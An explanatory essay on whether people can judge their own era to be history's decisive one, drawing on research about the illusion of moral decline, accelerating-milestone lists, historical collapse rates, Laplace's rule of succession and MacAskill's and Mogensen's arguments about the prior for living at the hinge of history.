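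### The illusion of moral decline

People also judge their own time by whatever comes to mind most easily, which psychologists call the *availability heuristic*. Wars and crimes stand out more than quiet days, and the news reports far more of them. *The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) provides the best evidence that this can distort comparisons between periods.

Mastroianni and Gilbert first collected 177 survey questions, put to some 220,000 Americans between 1949 and 2019, about whether people were becoming less moral. On 84% of the questions, most respondents said that morality had declined. Surveys from dozens of other countries gave similar results. The researchers then turned to 107 questions about the present, such as whether the respondent had been treated with respect the day before or had recently helped a stranger. Pollsters had put these to more than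 four million people between 1965 and 2020. The answers hardly changed over that period, though they should have become worse if morality had really been falling for decades.

The proposed explanation is that people hear more about bad behaviour than good, which makes the present look bad, and that the sting of bad memories fades faster than the pleasure of good ones, which makes the past look better than it did at the time. If this is right, the illusion should weaken when people have no memories to draw on. Participants in the original experiments did see little or no decline in the years before they were born.

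One weakness of these findings is that people's standards may have changed. If people now expect more respect than their grandparents did, stable answers could hide an improvement. If they expect less, the answers could hide a decline. The findings also concern everyday kindness and honesty, so they do not show that Bentivoglio was wrong about invading armies. They do show that a large majority can report a decline for seventy years whether or not one is taking place. But they measure the belief that things are getting worse, which is different from the belief that the present will decide the future.

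### A historian in 1525 and the thinning of memory

Memory could also create the impression that history is speeding up. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Schmidhuber listed the great events of the past 40,000 years and found that the gaps between them kept halving. He counted back from 2040 in lifetimes of 80 years. Modern humans began to spread from Africa 512 lifetimes before that date, the bow and arrow came at 256, agriculture at 128 and writing at 64. The series continued down to the personal computer and the World Wide Web at half a lifetime. If the gaps kept halving, infinitely many great events would have to happen before 2040.

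Schmidhuber then gave reasons to distrust his own list. He was born in 1963 and very much wanted to see the great convergence, so it suited him that it should come by about 2040. He also imagined a historian writing in 1525, who might have noticed that Europeans began printing around 1444, reached America 48 years later, and started the Reformation about 24 years after that. The next gaps should be 12 years, 6 years, 3 years and so on, and the sum is easy to work out:

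48 + 24 + 12 + 6 + … = 96, and 1444 + 96 = 1540

History should therefore have converged in 1540, fifteen years after the historian was writing. Schmidhuber's historian is hypothetical, but the example shows that a person can find an accelerating pattern in true dates even when no convergence is near.

Schmidhuber suggests that memory could produce this pattern. Suppose a society's history books give equal space to the periods from sixteen to eight lifetimes ago, eight to four, and four to two. Each chapter then covers half as many years as the one before it, and great events appear to crowd together as the present approaches, whether the book is written in 1525, 2025 or 2525. Schmidhuber thinks this may be why there have always been plenty of prophets. Consulting several historians, as the futurist Ray Kurzweil did to support his forecast of a "singularity", would not help much if they are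 all alive today and share the same distortion.

Theodore Modis, who studies growth curves, once had the same worry. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025), he recalls someone telling him in 2012 that Facebook belonged on his list of milestones because it was as important as the internet. He wondered whether people in a thousand years would have heard of either, and wrote that fading memory alone could explain why milestones cluster near the present.

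He now thinks that this effect does not apply to the largest milestones. His list has only 14 milestones over 700,000 years, from the domestication of fire to the arrival of artificial intelligence in 2023, and he expects events of that size to keep their rank. His forecasts also depend mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for people to have forgotten any of the most important events. He does not think that we have overlooked any recent milestones either, since people recognised the internet and artificial intelligence as milestones at once.

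This reply answers only half of the objection. Modis is probably right that nobody will forget agriculture or the printing press. But the milestones could also crowd together near the present because the list includes recent events that don't deserve a place, as Facebook nearly was. His method is sensitive to this error because it treats all 14 milestones as equally important and takes a short gap to mean a large jump in complexity. If the recent milestones are smaller than the early ones, much of the acceleration disappears. Combining several lists does not solve the problem, since they came from twentieth-century scientists, from Modis and a colleague, and from ChatGPT.

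Modis draws a different conclusion from the same data than Schmidhuber does. He fits a bell-shaped curve on which the complexity of human society peaks about now and will soon decline, with the next comparable milestone around 2050. He concludes, in the kind of claim Fowles described, that the baby boomers will have seen more complexity than any generation before or after them.

The memory argument applies only to lists of events that people chose for their importance. It does not affect measurements such as population or energy use, because anyone can check their growth without deciding which events were important.

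### How many people expect the end

Most people questioned in surveys do not think their generation is the last. In 2012, when some people took the Maya calendar to predict the end of the world that December, the polling company Ipsos asked 16,262 people in 21 countries whether the world would end in their lifetime. About 14% said it would, ranging from 6% in France to 22% in Turkey and the United States.

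The figures depend heavily on the wording of the question. In April 2022 the Pew Research Center surveyed 10,156 American adults, and 39% said that humanity is "living in the end times", but only about 10% said that Jesus would definitely or probably return during their lifetime. These answers are consistent because many Christians believe that the end times began with the apostles and may last for centuries more.

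More recently, the psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues surveyed more than 3,000 people in the United States and Canada and found that about a third of the Americans expected the world to end in their lifetime. This share is higher than the Ipsos figure for 2012, but the two studies used different questions and samples, so the difference does not show that the belief has spread.

None of these surveys asked whether the present is the decisive period of history. A person can expect the world to outlast them and still think, as Parfit did, that the next few centuries will be the most important in history. Nobody has comparable figures for 1506 or the third century BC either. The historical cases come from letters and speeches that people chose to keep, and historians would have been less likely to include a general's letter that described the times as fairly ordinary.

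### What the feeling is worth as evidence

Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of people in ordinary times think their own time decisive, and that 95% of people in decisive times do. The Bayes factor for one person's feeling is then

0.95 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1.2

The feeling of living in a decisive age should raise the probability that the present is decisive only slightly, for example from 1% to about 1.2%. People have this feeling in nearly all decisive times, but it is also very common in ordinary ones, so it is weak evidence. Millions of people sharing it adds little, because they read the same news and influence one another.

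If the feeling of living in a special age is worthless as evidence, the probability should stay at 1%. People are therefore wrong to argue that our age must be ordinary because every age has thought itself special. With these figures, only a *lack* of the feeling would lower the probability. That lack would be four times as common in ordinary times (20%) as in decisive ones (5%), so a person who felt nothing special about the present should lower the probability to about 0.25%.

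The result depends on the assumption that 80% of people in ordinary times had the feeling. If only 20% did, the factor would be almost 5, and the same person should raise their estimate from 1% to nearly 5%. The surveys suggest that only a minority believe the end is imminent, so it is an overstatement to say that everyone has always thought so. But nobody knows how common the belief is when the end really is close, so the factor cannot be calculated.

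### What a list of failed alarms can prove

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander attacked a popular use of such lists in *Desperately Trying to Fathom the Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024). He was responding to people who argue that we should not worry about artificial intelligence because rulers and doctors once feared coffee, which turned out to be harmless. Alexander could not see how the conclusion followed. One mistaken fear proves only that fears are sometimes mistaken, which nobody denies. An inductive argument would need more than one example, and it would have to account for the fears that came true, such as virologists' warnings for years before 2020 that a new respiratory virus would cause a pandemic.

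His objection applies equally to a longer list. Someone who looks for failed alarms will find hundreds, whether 50% or 99% of all alarms have failed. Each alarm also had its own evidence, so Miller's error about the Book of Daniel has no bearing on whether an asteroid is heading for Earth.

A warning of disaster may also have been reasonable even if the disaster never came. In December 1960, the British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow told American scientists that if the nuclear arms race continued, some of the bombs would certainly go off within ten years. None did, and he was wrong to call it certain. But the Cuban missile crisis came less than two years later, and someone who had put the chance at one in three could have been right, since a single outcome can't settle which probability was reasonable.

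Every forecast of human extinction in the historical record must have failed, however great the danger was, because nobody would have survived to record a correct one. Smaller disasters, such as the fall of the six states that Qin conquered, leave survivors who can record who predicted them.

Alexander's objection is sound, but the record is still useful. If the employee in the alarm example knows that her office alarm sounded on many days last year when there was no fire, she has learned that it is easy to set off. She still does not know whether it would sound in a real fire, but she should treat the noise as weaker evidence of one. A record of errors likewise affects how far to trust the method that produced them, and every later conclusion that rests on that method. MacAskill made a similar point in his 2019 post, where he gave bias as one reason to discount the evidence for the hinge.

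The methods in these cases differ widely. Miller interpreted scripture, the historian of 1525 extended a series of dates, and Bentivoglio compared a terrible present with a past he remembered as happy. Anyone who argues in one of these ways that the present is decisive should expect little trust. An argument about how a particular weapon or technology works is harder to dismiss by pointing to the record of past announcements, although Snow's overconfidence shows that informed people can misjudge weapons and technologies too.

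One useful check is whether the same argument would have seemed just as good in an earlier century. The argument that the gaps between great events keep halving would have seemed as convincing in 1525 as in 2006, and so would the feeling that everything is getting worse. Li Si's argument, as he told the king, would have failed in the time of Duke Mu, when there were too many lords and Zhou was still too strong.

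## How often civilisations are disrupted

To judge a warning of collapse, people need to know how often societies collapse as well as how often someone has wrongly predicted it. A record of false predictions doesn't show how often collapse happens. The rate of collapse also depends on what we count. Qin's conquest of six states and its own fall soon afterwards could reasonably be counted as seven endings in a generation, or seen as the violent start of a lasting imperial order.

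### How long states last

Researchers have the best data on one kind of disruption, the end of a state. *The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman 2011) studied 41 empires that existed between 3000 BC and AD 600, using dates compiled by the political scientist Rein Taagepera. The empires lasted about 220 years on average. Their lifespans followed an exponential distribution, the pattern that results when the risk of ending is the same every year. An empire that had lasted 200 years was as likely to fall in the next year as one that had lasted 20.

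Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the test on 168 empires from the last five thousand years and found the same pattern, with a mean lifespan of 298 years and a median of 210. The median of an exponential distribution is always about 69% of the mean, because a few very long-lived cases pull the mean up. Estimates that empires last "about 200" and "about 300" years can therefore both come from the same data. Ciliberti also found that empires lasting less than three centuries typically stayed at full size until they ended, so an empire that showed no decline could still be close to its end.

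The largest collection is *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024) by Luke Kemp, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. It lists more than 440 states from 3100 BC to AD 2021. Kemp defines a state as a set of centralised institutions that extract resources by coercion from the people of a territory and impose rules on them. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), he puts the average lifespan of a state at 326 years, and that of the biggest empires, which covered more than a million square kilometres, at 155.

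*The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), by Marten Scheffer of Wageningen University and colleagues including Kemp, challenges the idea that age makes no difference. It studied 324 pre-modern states from the same database and found that the risk of ending rose over a state's first two centuries and then levelled off. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports a similar result from a separate database of 291 societies. The risk rises much more slowly for states than for people, whose risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). If Scheffer's team is right, a young state faces a lower risk than average, but a state that has survived for 500 years faces about the same risk as one that has survived for 250.

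### From a yearly rate to a century

A mean lifespan of 326 years corresponds to a constant risk of 1 in 326, or about 0.3% a year. To find the risk over a century, suppose that an event has a probability *p* each year and that the years are independent. The chance of getting through one year without it is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through a hundred years is that number multiplied by itself a hundred times. The chance of at least one event in a century is therefore

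1 − (1 − *p*)^100

A risk of 0.1% a year gives about 10% a century, close to the result of multiplying by 100. A risk of 1% a year gives about 63% a century, well below the 100% from multiplication, because some centuries would have two or three such events and others none. For a state with Kemp's average lifespan, the formula gives 26% a century.

The formula needs a known rate, but people often have only a guess. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0% or 2%, which averages 1%. The chance of at least one event in a century is then 43%, compared with 63% if the risk were known to be 1%. It is lower because there is a 50% chance that the risk is zero and no event will ever happen. In general, uncertainty about the rate lowers the chance of at least one event over a long period, compared with knowing that the rate equals the average.

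It also matters whether a rate applies to one country or to the whole world. The world has more than 190 states, so an annual risk of 0.3% for each would mean about three states ending every five years, or about twenty since 1990. Only a handful have disappeared in that time, including the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia, Czechoslovakia and East Germany. Counting coups and revolutions would bring the total closer to twenty, and Kemp's data on earlier periods include some such events.

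### Slumps, wars and epidemics

Economic disasters are much more common than the end of a state. *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870* (Barro and Ursúa, 2008) defines a disaster as a fall of at least 10% in a country's output or consumption per person, measured from peak to trough. Using output figures for about three dozen countries and consumption figures for about two dozen, it estimates that a country has a 3.5% chance of entering a disaster each year. The average disaster cut output or consumption by a little over a fifth and lasted about three and a half years. If disasters arrived independently, a country would have a 97% chance of at least one in a century. The true chance is probably somewhat lower, because disasters clustered around the two world wars and the Great Depression.

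The usual source for wars between states is the Correlates of War project. *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) uses its list of 95 wars from 1823 to 2003 and finds that their sizes follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which most wars are small but a few account for most of the deaths. Only the two world wars killed more than five million people in battle. Two such wars in 181 years imply about a 1.1% chance of one in any year, or a 67% chance of at least one in a century, although an estimate based on two events is very uncertain. The list also omits civil wars, such as the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, in which some 20 million people died, mostly of hunger and disease.

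At a rate of 1.1% a year, the chance of going eighty years without a great war is about 41%. The absence of a third world war since 1945 could therefore easily be luck, although many people think that great wars have become rarer. In a more careful analysis, Clauset calculated that the relative peace since the Second World War would have to last another 100 to 140 years before statisticians could distinguish it from a random lull.

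Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb, in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2016), studied two thousand years of conflicts, adjusting for gaps and errors in the sources. They found no sign that a long time without a very large conflict makes the next one more or less likely. They also estimated that the true average severity of conflicts is at least three times the recorded average. When severity varies this much, most short records don't include the worst conflict that could have happened, so people who average known conflicts tend to underestimate the danger.

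Epidemics vary in the same way. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marco Marani and colleagues assembled a worldwide record of epidemics since 1600 and measured each one's intensity by the share of the world's people it killed per year. The yearly chance of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza varied between 0.3% and 1.9% over the period, equivalent to between 26% and 85% a century. They warned that the chance of extreme epidemics could increase as much as threefold in the coming decades, because environmental change is bringing people into contact with more animal diseases.

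Events that kill a large share of humanity are rarer still. Two in the last two thousand years may each have killed about a tenth of all people alive: the Black Death, and the wave of disease, war and enslavement that followed the arrival of Europeans in the Americas. Alexander Koch and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the second had killed about 55 million people by 1600. Two events in twenty centuries is a rate of 0.1% a year, or about 10% a century. This figure is also rough, because the deaths in the Americas were spread over a hundred years and historians' estimates of earlier populations vary widely.

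### Extinction from natural causes

Nobody can count past human extinctions. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, asked instead how high the natural risk could have been, given that people are still here. If the rate of extinction is μ a year, the chance of surviving for *t* years is

*e*^(−μ*t*)

They took *t* as 200,000 years, a cautious figure for the age of *Homo sapiens*. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so they regard higher rates as almost impossible. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be about one in ten, so they think the true rate is probably lower. If the count starts with the first members of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, this second limit falls to 1 in 870,000.

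Only survivors can do this calculation, which could bias the result. If humans needed a long time to develop science, any humans able to date fossils would find that their species had survived for a long time, whatever the risk had been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this bias and found it surprisingly small. If extinction were very likely in any given millennium, the few species that lived to develop science would mostly have developed it early, so they would look back on a short history. In the simplest model, where science depends on a single chance step, allowing for the bias raises the limits by less than a factor of two.

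The bias becomes severe only if science had to take close to 200,000 years to develop. They find this implausible because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

The fossil record is consistent with the limits. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and asteroids at least five kilometres across strike the Earth about once every six million years. Archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived both before and after the most severe supervolcanic eruption of the last two million years, which took place 74,000 years ago. One estimate of a supervolcanic eruption every 17,000 years can therefore still fit the limits, although the rate at first seems too high.

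| Event | Evidence | Chance per year | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output or consumption per person falls by 10% or more in a given country | Barro and Ursúa, since 1870 | 3.5% | 97% |
| A given empire ends | Arbesman, 41 empires; Ciliberti, 168 empires | 0.3–0.5% | 29–37% |
| A given state ends | Kemp, mean lifespan of 326 years | 0.3% | 26% |
| War with more than 5 million battle deaths | Two in the Correlates of War list, 1823–2003 | 1.1% | 67% |
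| Epidemic as intense as that of 1918 | Marani and colleagues, since 1600 | 0.3–1.9% | 26–85% |
| About a tenth of humanity dies | Two cases in 2,000 years | 0.1% | 10% |
| Humanity goes extinct from natural causes | Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, 200,000 years of survival | Probably below 0.0012% | Probably below 0.12% |

At these rates, a person who lives to 80 in one country has about a 94% chance of seeing an economic disaster there, a 59% chance of living through a war on the scale of the world wars, and a 22% chance of outliving the state. Palmer's view that upheaval is normal fits these figures well.

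### When an event has never happened

The table has no row for the collapse of civilisation everywhere, because it has never happened. A rate of zero would be a poor estimate, just as someone who has driven for a year without an accident should not conclude that accidents are impossible. In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a standard way of dealing with such cases. Suppose that an event has a fixed but unknown chance *p* of happening in each period, and that at the start every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *n* periods without the event, the chance that it will happen in the next one is the average of *p*, weighted by how well each value fits the record:

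∫ *p*(1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* = 1 ÷ (*n* + 2)

States have existed for about fifty centuries without a global collapse, so Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 in 52 chance, or about 2%, of one in the next century. About eight decades have passed since 1945 without a nuclear war between states, so the same rule gives a 1 in 10 chance of one in the next decade.

The length of the periods makes little difference. Dividing the same eight decades into eighty years gives about 11% for the next ten years instead of 10%. The choice of starting date and reference class makes a very large difference, as these estimates for the collapse of civilisation show:

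- *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 3,000 centuries, which gives about 0.03% for the next century. For most of that time there was no civilisation to collapse.
- Starting with the first states, fifty centuries ago, gives about 2%. But until Columbus, people in the Americas and Eurasia had almost no contact, so a global collapse would have required separate societies to fail at the same time by coincidence.
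- Regular contact between the hemispheres began about five centuries ago. Starting there gives 14%.
- Starting with the industrial economy, about two centuries ago, gives 25%.

The last estimate is about 750 times the first, although all four apply the same rule to periods without a global collapse. Most of the difference comes from which past centuries are treated as similar to the next one. A short record also keeps the result close to Laplace's starting assumption, which gives any event, however outlandish, a 50% chance in the first period. An estimate of 25% after two centuries therefore reflects that assumption more than anything that happened in those centuries.

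The estimate also depends on what counts as an event. If *s* events have happened in *n* periods, Laplace's general rule gives a probability of (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2) for the next period. Counting the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as a nuclear war gives one event in eight decades instead of none, which doubles the estimate for the next decade to 20%. The rule also ignores near misses, which surely make the record less reassuring. Kemp says that the world has come frighteningly close to nuclear war at least a dozen times.

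The late Bronze Age shows how hard it can be to choose a reference class. Around 1200 BC, a network of states that included Egypt, Mycenaean Greece and Babylonia began to collapse, and within a century most of it had gone. Egypt survived in a weakened form. Someone living in Greece may have thought that civilisation was ending everywhere. If the class is the whole connected world that people belonged to, the last fifty centuries contain at least one collapse, and the estimate for the next century rises from 2% to about 4%. If the class is the whole planet, the same event was only a regional disaster, which did not involve people in China.

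### What the counts leave out

States end more often than societies collapse. The dates in Kemp's dataset mark any major change in a state's form, function or sovereignty, from a true collapse to a change of dynasty or Rome's change from republic to empire. He hopes to separate these cases in future, which he says would make the data far more useful. In *Goliath's Curse* he writes that most states did not end in societal collapse, in which government, the economy and population break down together. Nobody has established what proportion did, but if it were one in ten, a given state's risk of collapse would be about 3% a century, compared with a 26% risk of ending in any way.

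Even a real collapse affected people differently. Kemp imagines a woman born in Roman Britain in AD 360, who by sixty would have seen the towns, coinage and soldiers disappear. An aristocrat in southern France over the same years might have noticed only that he paid his taxes to someone else. At Cahokia, near the Mississippi, the collapse was complete. It had between 10,000 and 15,000 people in the late eleventh century, lost half of them within fifty years of the first signs of trouble, and was empty a little over a century after that.

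Some people may have gained when states fell. In *The rewards of ruin*, Kemp cites the heights of skeletons as evidence, since taller people have usually had better food and less disease. Men across the eastern Mediterranean grew taller after the Bronze Age states fell, as did people in continental Europe after the fall of Rome. Kemp suggests that farmers ate better once nobody collected their grain as tax. He also argues that many population losses were partly due to migration. In the recent Syrian civil war, about twenty people fled their homes for every one who died, and archaeologists who find an emptied city cannot easily tell whether its inhabitants died or left.

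This evidence weakens the idea that collapse was always a catastrophe, but it is biased towards survivors. Kemp acknowledges that fewer people meant higher wages, so the survivors may have been healthier partly because so many others had died. Skeletons from the next century can show how the survivors' descendants lived, but their average health leaves out people who died young in the crisis or never had children.

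Written records have a different bias, because the people who kept them often had reasons to make a collapse sound worse. An inscription in the tomb of Ankhtifi, a provincial governor in Egypt around the end of the Old Kingdom, describes people so hungry that they ate their children. Archaeologists have found evidence of drought and conflict at the time but none of mass death or cannibalism. The inscription celebrated Ankhtifi's achievements, and a worse crisis made him look more heroic. Later scribes who wrote about the period worked for new pharaohs, who had an interest in portraying life without a pharaoh as chaos.

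Other gaps in the record probably make states seem more durable than they were. A state that failed within twenty years and left no writing is less likely to appear in a database than one that ruled for five centuries. Kemp also had to leave out thirty societies, including the Maya, the Indus Valley civilisation and Rapa Nui (Easter Island), because experts could not agree on their dates or on whether they were states. These three are among the most famous cases in books about collapse, but writers disagree about what happened to them, and Aeon's *Do civilisations collapse?* questions whether the Maya and the Easter Islanders experienced an apocalypse.

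Counting changes of dynasty as endings overstates how often societies collapsed, while missing short-lived states understates it. The first error is probably larger, because by Kemp's account most endings were not collapses. The table's figures for states and empires are therefore best read as upper estimates of the frequency of collapse.

### Whether a modern collapse would be worse

Kemp does not expect a modern collapse to be as mild as many earlier ones. In an excerpt in CSER's *Civilisational collapse has a bright past* (2019), he says the outcome depends partly on how easily people can return to another way of living. A farmer under a failing empire could often stop paying taxes and go on farming. Most people today live in cities, buy their food, and have no land to return to and no farming skills. The blog post *Are we on the road to civilisation collapse?* reports that Kemp compares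 this to climbing a ladder whose rungs fall away. A fall from near the bottom does little harm, but any fall from high enough could be fatal.

Kemp also thinks trouble would spread further. His publisher, Penguin, summarises his view as a world living under a "single global Goliath", his word for a society built on hierarchies that control people and energy by force. When past empires fell, outsiders could carry on or move in. Today the failure of a superpower could set off others. Kemp and his colleagues, quoted by Resilience, cite the financial crisis of 2007–2008 and Covid-19 as shocks that connections between countries made worse. A society that falls now may also leave behind nuclear weapons, which no collapsing empire of the past had.

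Connections can also limit the damage. Before modern transport, a region with a failed harvest often starved, while today it can usually import grain. The two shocks that Kemp's group cites spread quickly, but world output was growing again within about a year of each fall. Knowledge is harder to lose now that libraries and computers on every continent hold copies of it. *Goliath's Curse* describes many languages, customs and skills that outlived the states that had promoted them. About ten million people still speak Quechua, the language of the Inca Empire.

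Both sides could be right. A connected world can share the damage from small shocks, so that fewer of them bring down a state, but it can also fail in many places at once when a shock is too large to share. Ordinary disasters would then become rarer and the worst ones more likely. The calmer record would make people feel safer even though they weren't.

Kemp's ladder is an argument that a collapse would do more harm, and it leaves open how often collapses happen. A worse collapse also need not mean extinction. *Extinction of the human species* points out that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of places where humans live, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. Kemp is pessimistic about likelihood too, and told Carrington of the Guardian (2025), in *Give Us Equality or Give Us Death?*, that "self-termination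 is most likely". The Irish Times (2025), reviewing his book, called him well qualified but his introduction "typically melodramatic". The average lifespan of ancient states gives little support to such a strong forecast, which has to rest on his view of present dangers.

Scheffer makes the more modest claim, in a University of Exeter press release, that modern societies can't expect to be immune to the mechanisms that destabilised earlier ones, such as perceived unfairness and scarcity. This is a good reason to take past rates of collapse seriously for those causes, even though the states in his study ended before modern medicine, mass education or artificial fertiliser.

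### Causes without a long record

The limits on the rate of natural extinction apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress that humanity's 200,000 years of survival cannot be used to estimate the risk from nuclear weapons or human-caused climate change, which earlier people never faced. Their example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. If only one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk that year would still have been more than four times their most cautious limit on the natural rate.

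The natural rate is a useful starting point for dangers that mix old and new causes. For example, air travel can spread a natural disease that would once have stayed in one valley. Someone who claims that natural disease now has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of wiping out humanity must believe that modern conditions have multiplied the old risk by at least 14, and perhaps by 870. That could be true, but they would need to explain how modern conditions have raised the risk that much.

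The same method of calculation shows that eighty years without nuclear war are weak evidence about how likely one is. If the risk had been 2.8% every year since 1945, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long would have been about 10%. Yet the same annual risk would make nuclear war about 94% likely over a century. Eighty years without one would also be expected if the risk were close to zero. The record therefore rules out only very high estimates of the risk, and weapons or technologies that have existed for ten years have hardly any record at all.

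Base rates are therefore better evidence for some claims than for others. For wars, slumps, epidemics and the fall of governments, they are good evidence that severe disruption within a lifetime is normal, and anyone who expects to reach old age without any should explain why. They also give reason to doubt that an ordinary crisis, even one that destroys a state, will bring down civilisation everywhere, since thousands of years of such crises never have. But whether a new cause could do so depends on how that cause works, which the fate of 440 states can't settle. Estimates of total existential risk this century depend mostly on claims about new causes.

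## The argument that we are unlikely to live at the most important time

MacAskill's first argument against the hinge hypothesis also starts from a base rate, but it does not rely on a record of past disasters. He asks how likely any one person is to be among the most influential, given the number of people who will ever live.

He relies on the self-sampling assumption, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2002. It is the rule that one should reason as if drawn at random from all observers in one's reference class. Mogensen gives the example of a party whose host secretly admires 4 of the 20 guests. A guest who knows nothing else should put the chance of being one of them at 20%. In the same way, MacAskill says, someone in Scotland starts with a chance of 100 in 5.4 million of being among the country's 100 funniest people. For influence, the rule is

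P(I am among the *m* most influential, if *n* people ever live) = *m* ÷ *n*

Next he estimates *n*. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, which is ten million centuries. With only one billion people in each century, 10,000 trillion people are still to come. The Milky Way has about 100 billion stars, and if humanity settled one in a thousand of them as densely as the Earth, the total would reach a trillion trillion, or 10^24. The chance of being among the million most influential is then

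10^6 ÷ 10^24 = 10^−18

This chance is one in a million trillion, roughly the chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row. If only a hundred trillion people ever live, the chance is still one in 100 million.

MacAskill then asks how much evidence it would take to raise one in 100 million to 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. The Bayes factor needed is the new odds divided by the old:

(1 ÷ 9) ÷ (1 ÷ 99,999,999) ≈ 11 million

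He rounds this to ten million. He says the arguments for the hinge are informal, mostly concern future events, and have had little scrutiny from outside critics. He sees no reason to give them a factor much larger than the roughly 3 provided by a trial that just reaches statistical significance. Several arguments together could give a larger factor, since the factors for independent pieces of evidence multiply. But even three independent arguments, each strong enough to count as "decisive", would give a factor of only a million, and the arguments for the hinge are far from independent.

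### Why the conclusion looks fishy

A tiny prior is not enough to discredit a belief. If you shuffle a pack of cards and deal them face up, the chance of getting that exact order was about 1 in 10^68, yet you should still believe that you got it. MacAskill contrasts this with dealing the cards in perfect order, from the two to the ace of each suit. A fair shuffle is as likely to produce that order as any other, but you should suspect that nobody shuffled the pack.

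He calls the second result "fishy". The perfect order has a rival explanation that is not wildly improbable and that would make the result likely. The jumbled order has none. For someone who concludes that they are among the most influential people ever, the rival explanation is that they have reasoned badly:

P(reasoning badly) × P(seems like the hinge, if reasoning badly) ≫ P(reasoning well) × P(seems like the hinge, if reasoning well)

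As an illustration, suppose you are 99% sure that your reasoning is sound. Suppose also that sound reasoning leads you to conclude that you live at the hinge of history only when you do, which has a prior probability of one in 100 million, and that bad reasoning leads you to the same conclusion one time in 100. The chance that your reasoning is bad and leads to this conclusion is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. The chance that it is sound and leads to this conclusion is about 1 in 100 million. If you reach the conclusion, you are therefore about 10,000 times as likely to be mistaken as right, even though you started out almost certain of your reasoning.

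MacAskill has further reasons to suspect a mistake, including the biases already described. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, he also estimated how often people who were not at the hinge would have had convincing evidence that they were. He guessed one century in 100, which he thought was conservative, given the lives of the great religious founders, the Reformation, the start of the Industrial Revolution and the two world wars. The Bayes factor could then be at most 100, even if people at the real hinge were certain to have such evidence. That would raise the probability from his prior at the time, 1 in 100,000, to only 1 in 1,000.

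This limit matters more than MacAskill's particular guess. A Bayes factor cannot exceed one divided by the rate of false alarms, so a factor of ten million needs a false alarm rate below one in ten million. Historical records are too short to establish a rate that low. Only an understanding of how a particular danger or technology works could establish it, and MacAskill doubts that anyone understands them well enough. But he groups very different kinds of evidence together in his estimate. A physicist who knew what a hydrogen bomb could do was less likely to be wrong about whether people of the time could destroy themselves than a monk who thought the Reformation decisive.

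People can also wrongly think their own time is ordinary. A commenter on the 2019 post said Lucretius and Newton both made this mistake. Each noticed how many inventions were recent and explained this by supposing that the world, or humanity, was still young. MacAskill correctly replied that such mistakes do not make it any less common for people to wrongly think their time is especially important. In a footnote, he put the probability of the hinge hypothesis at between 0.1% and 1%, a range he said felt "very made-up". He has since moved closer to the hinge view.

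### When nobody knows how long the future will be

In a reply published in *Analysis*, Mogensen accepts the self-sampling assumption but questions the calculations that people may base on it. MacAskill assumes an enormous future population in his figures, whereas on Parfit's version of the hypothesis nobody knows how large that population will be.

A raffle shows why this matters. You hold one ticket, and the organisers are equally likely to have sold 2 tickets or 200. The average is 101, so you might think that your chance of winning is 1 in 101. In fact, you have a half chance of being in the small raffle, where you win half the time, and a half chance of being in the large one:

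½ × ½ + ½ × 1/200 ≈ 25%

Mogensen applies the same reasoning to influence. Let *N* be the number of people alive now or still to come, counted in millions. If *N* is known to be *n*, the prior for being among the million most influential is 1/*n*. If *N* is uncertain, the prior is the average of 1/*n* over all the possible values, weighted by their probabilities:

P(top million) = Σ P(*N* = *n*) × 1/*n* = E(1/*N*)

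Here E stands for the expected value. The correct quantity is E(1/*N*), which is easily mistaken for 1/E(*N*), or 1 divided by the average population. E(1/*N*) is never smaller, and it can be vastly larger when both very small and very large populations are possible.

Mogensen supposes a 10% chance that the present generation, 7.7 billion people when he made the estimate, is the last. In millions, *N* would then be 7,700. This possibility alone contributes

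0.1 × 1/7,700 ≈ 1.3 × 10^−5

or about 1 in 77,000. That is thirteen orders of magnitude above one in a million trillion. Reaching 10% would now take a Bayes factor of about 8,600.

The 2019 post contained a version of the mistake. MacAskill gave civilisation a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, calculated an expected future of a million centuries, and took one in a million as the prior for each century. William Kiely objected in the comments that the prior for this century must be at least as high as the chance that civilisation ends in it, since there would then be no later centuries that could be more important. MacAskill admitted that he had "messed up this bit", and later added a note to the post calling his argument from priors "very poorly stated". His chapter avoids the error by making a vast future part of the hypothesis.

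### Where the increase comes from

In Mogensen's example, the short future contributes 1.3 × 10^−5 to the total. If the other 90% of the probability goes to a future of a trillion trillion people, that future contributes only 0.9 × 10^−18, so nearly all the increase comes from the case in which humanity is about to die out. Someone who learned only that they were among the million most influential people should conclude that almost nobody would come after them.

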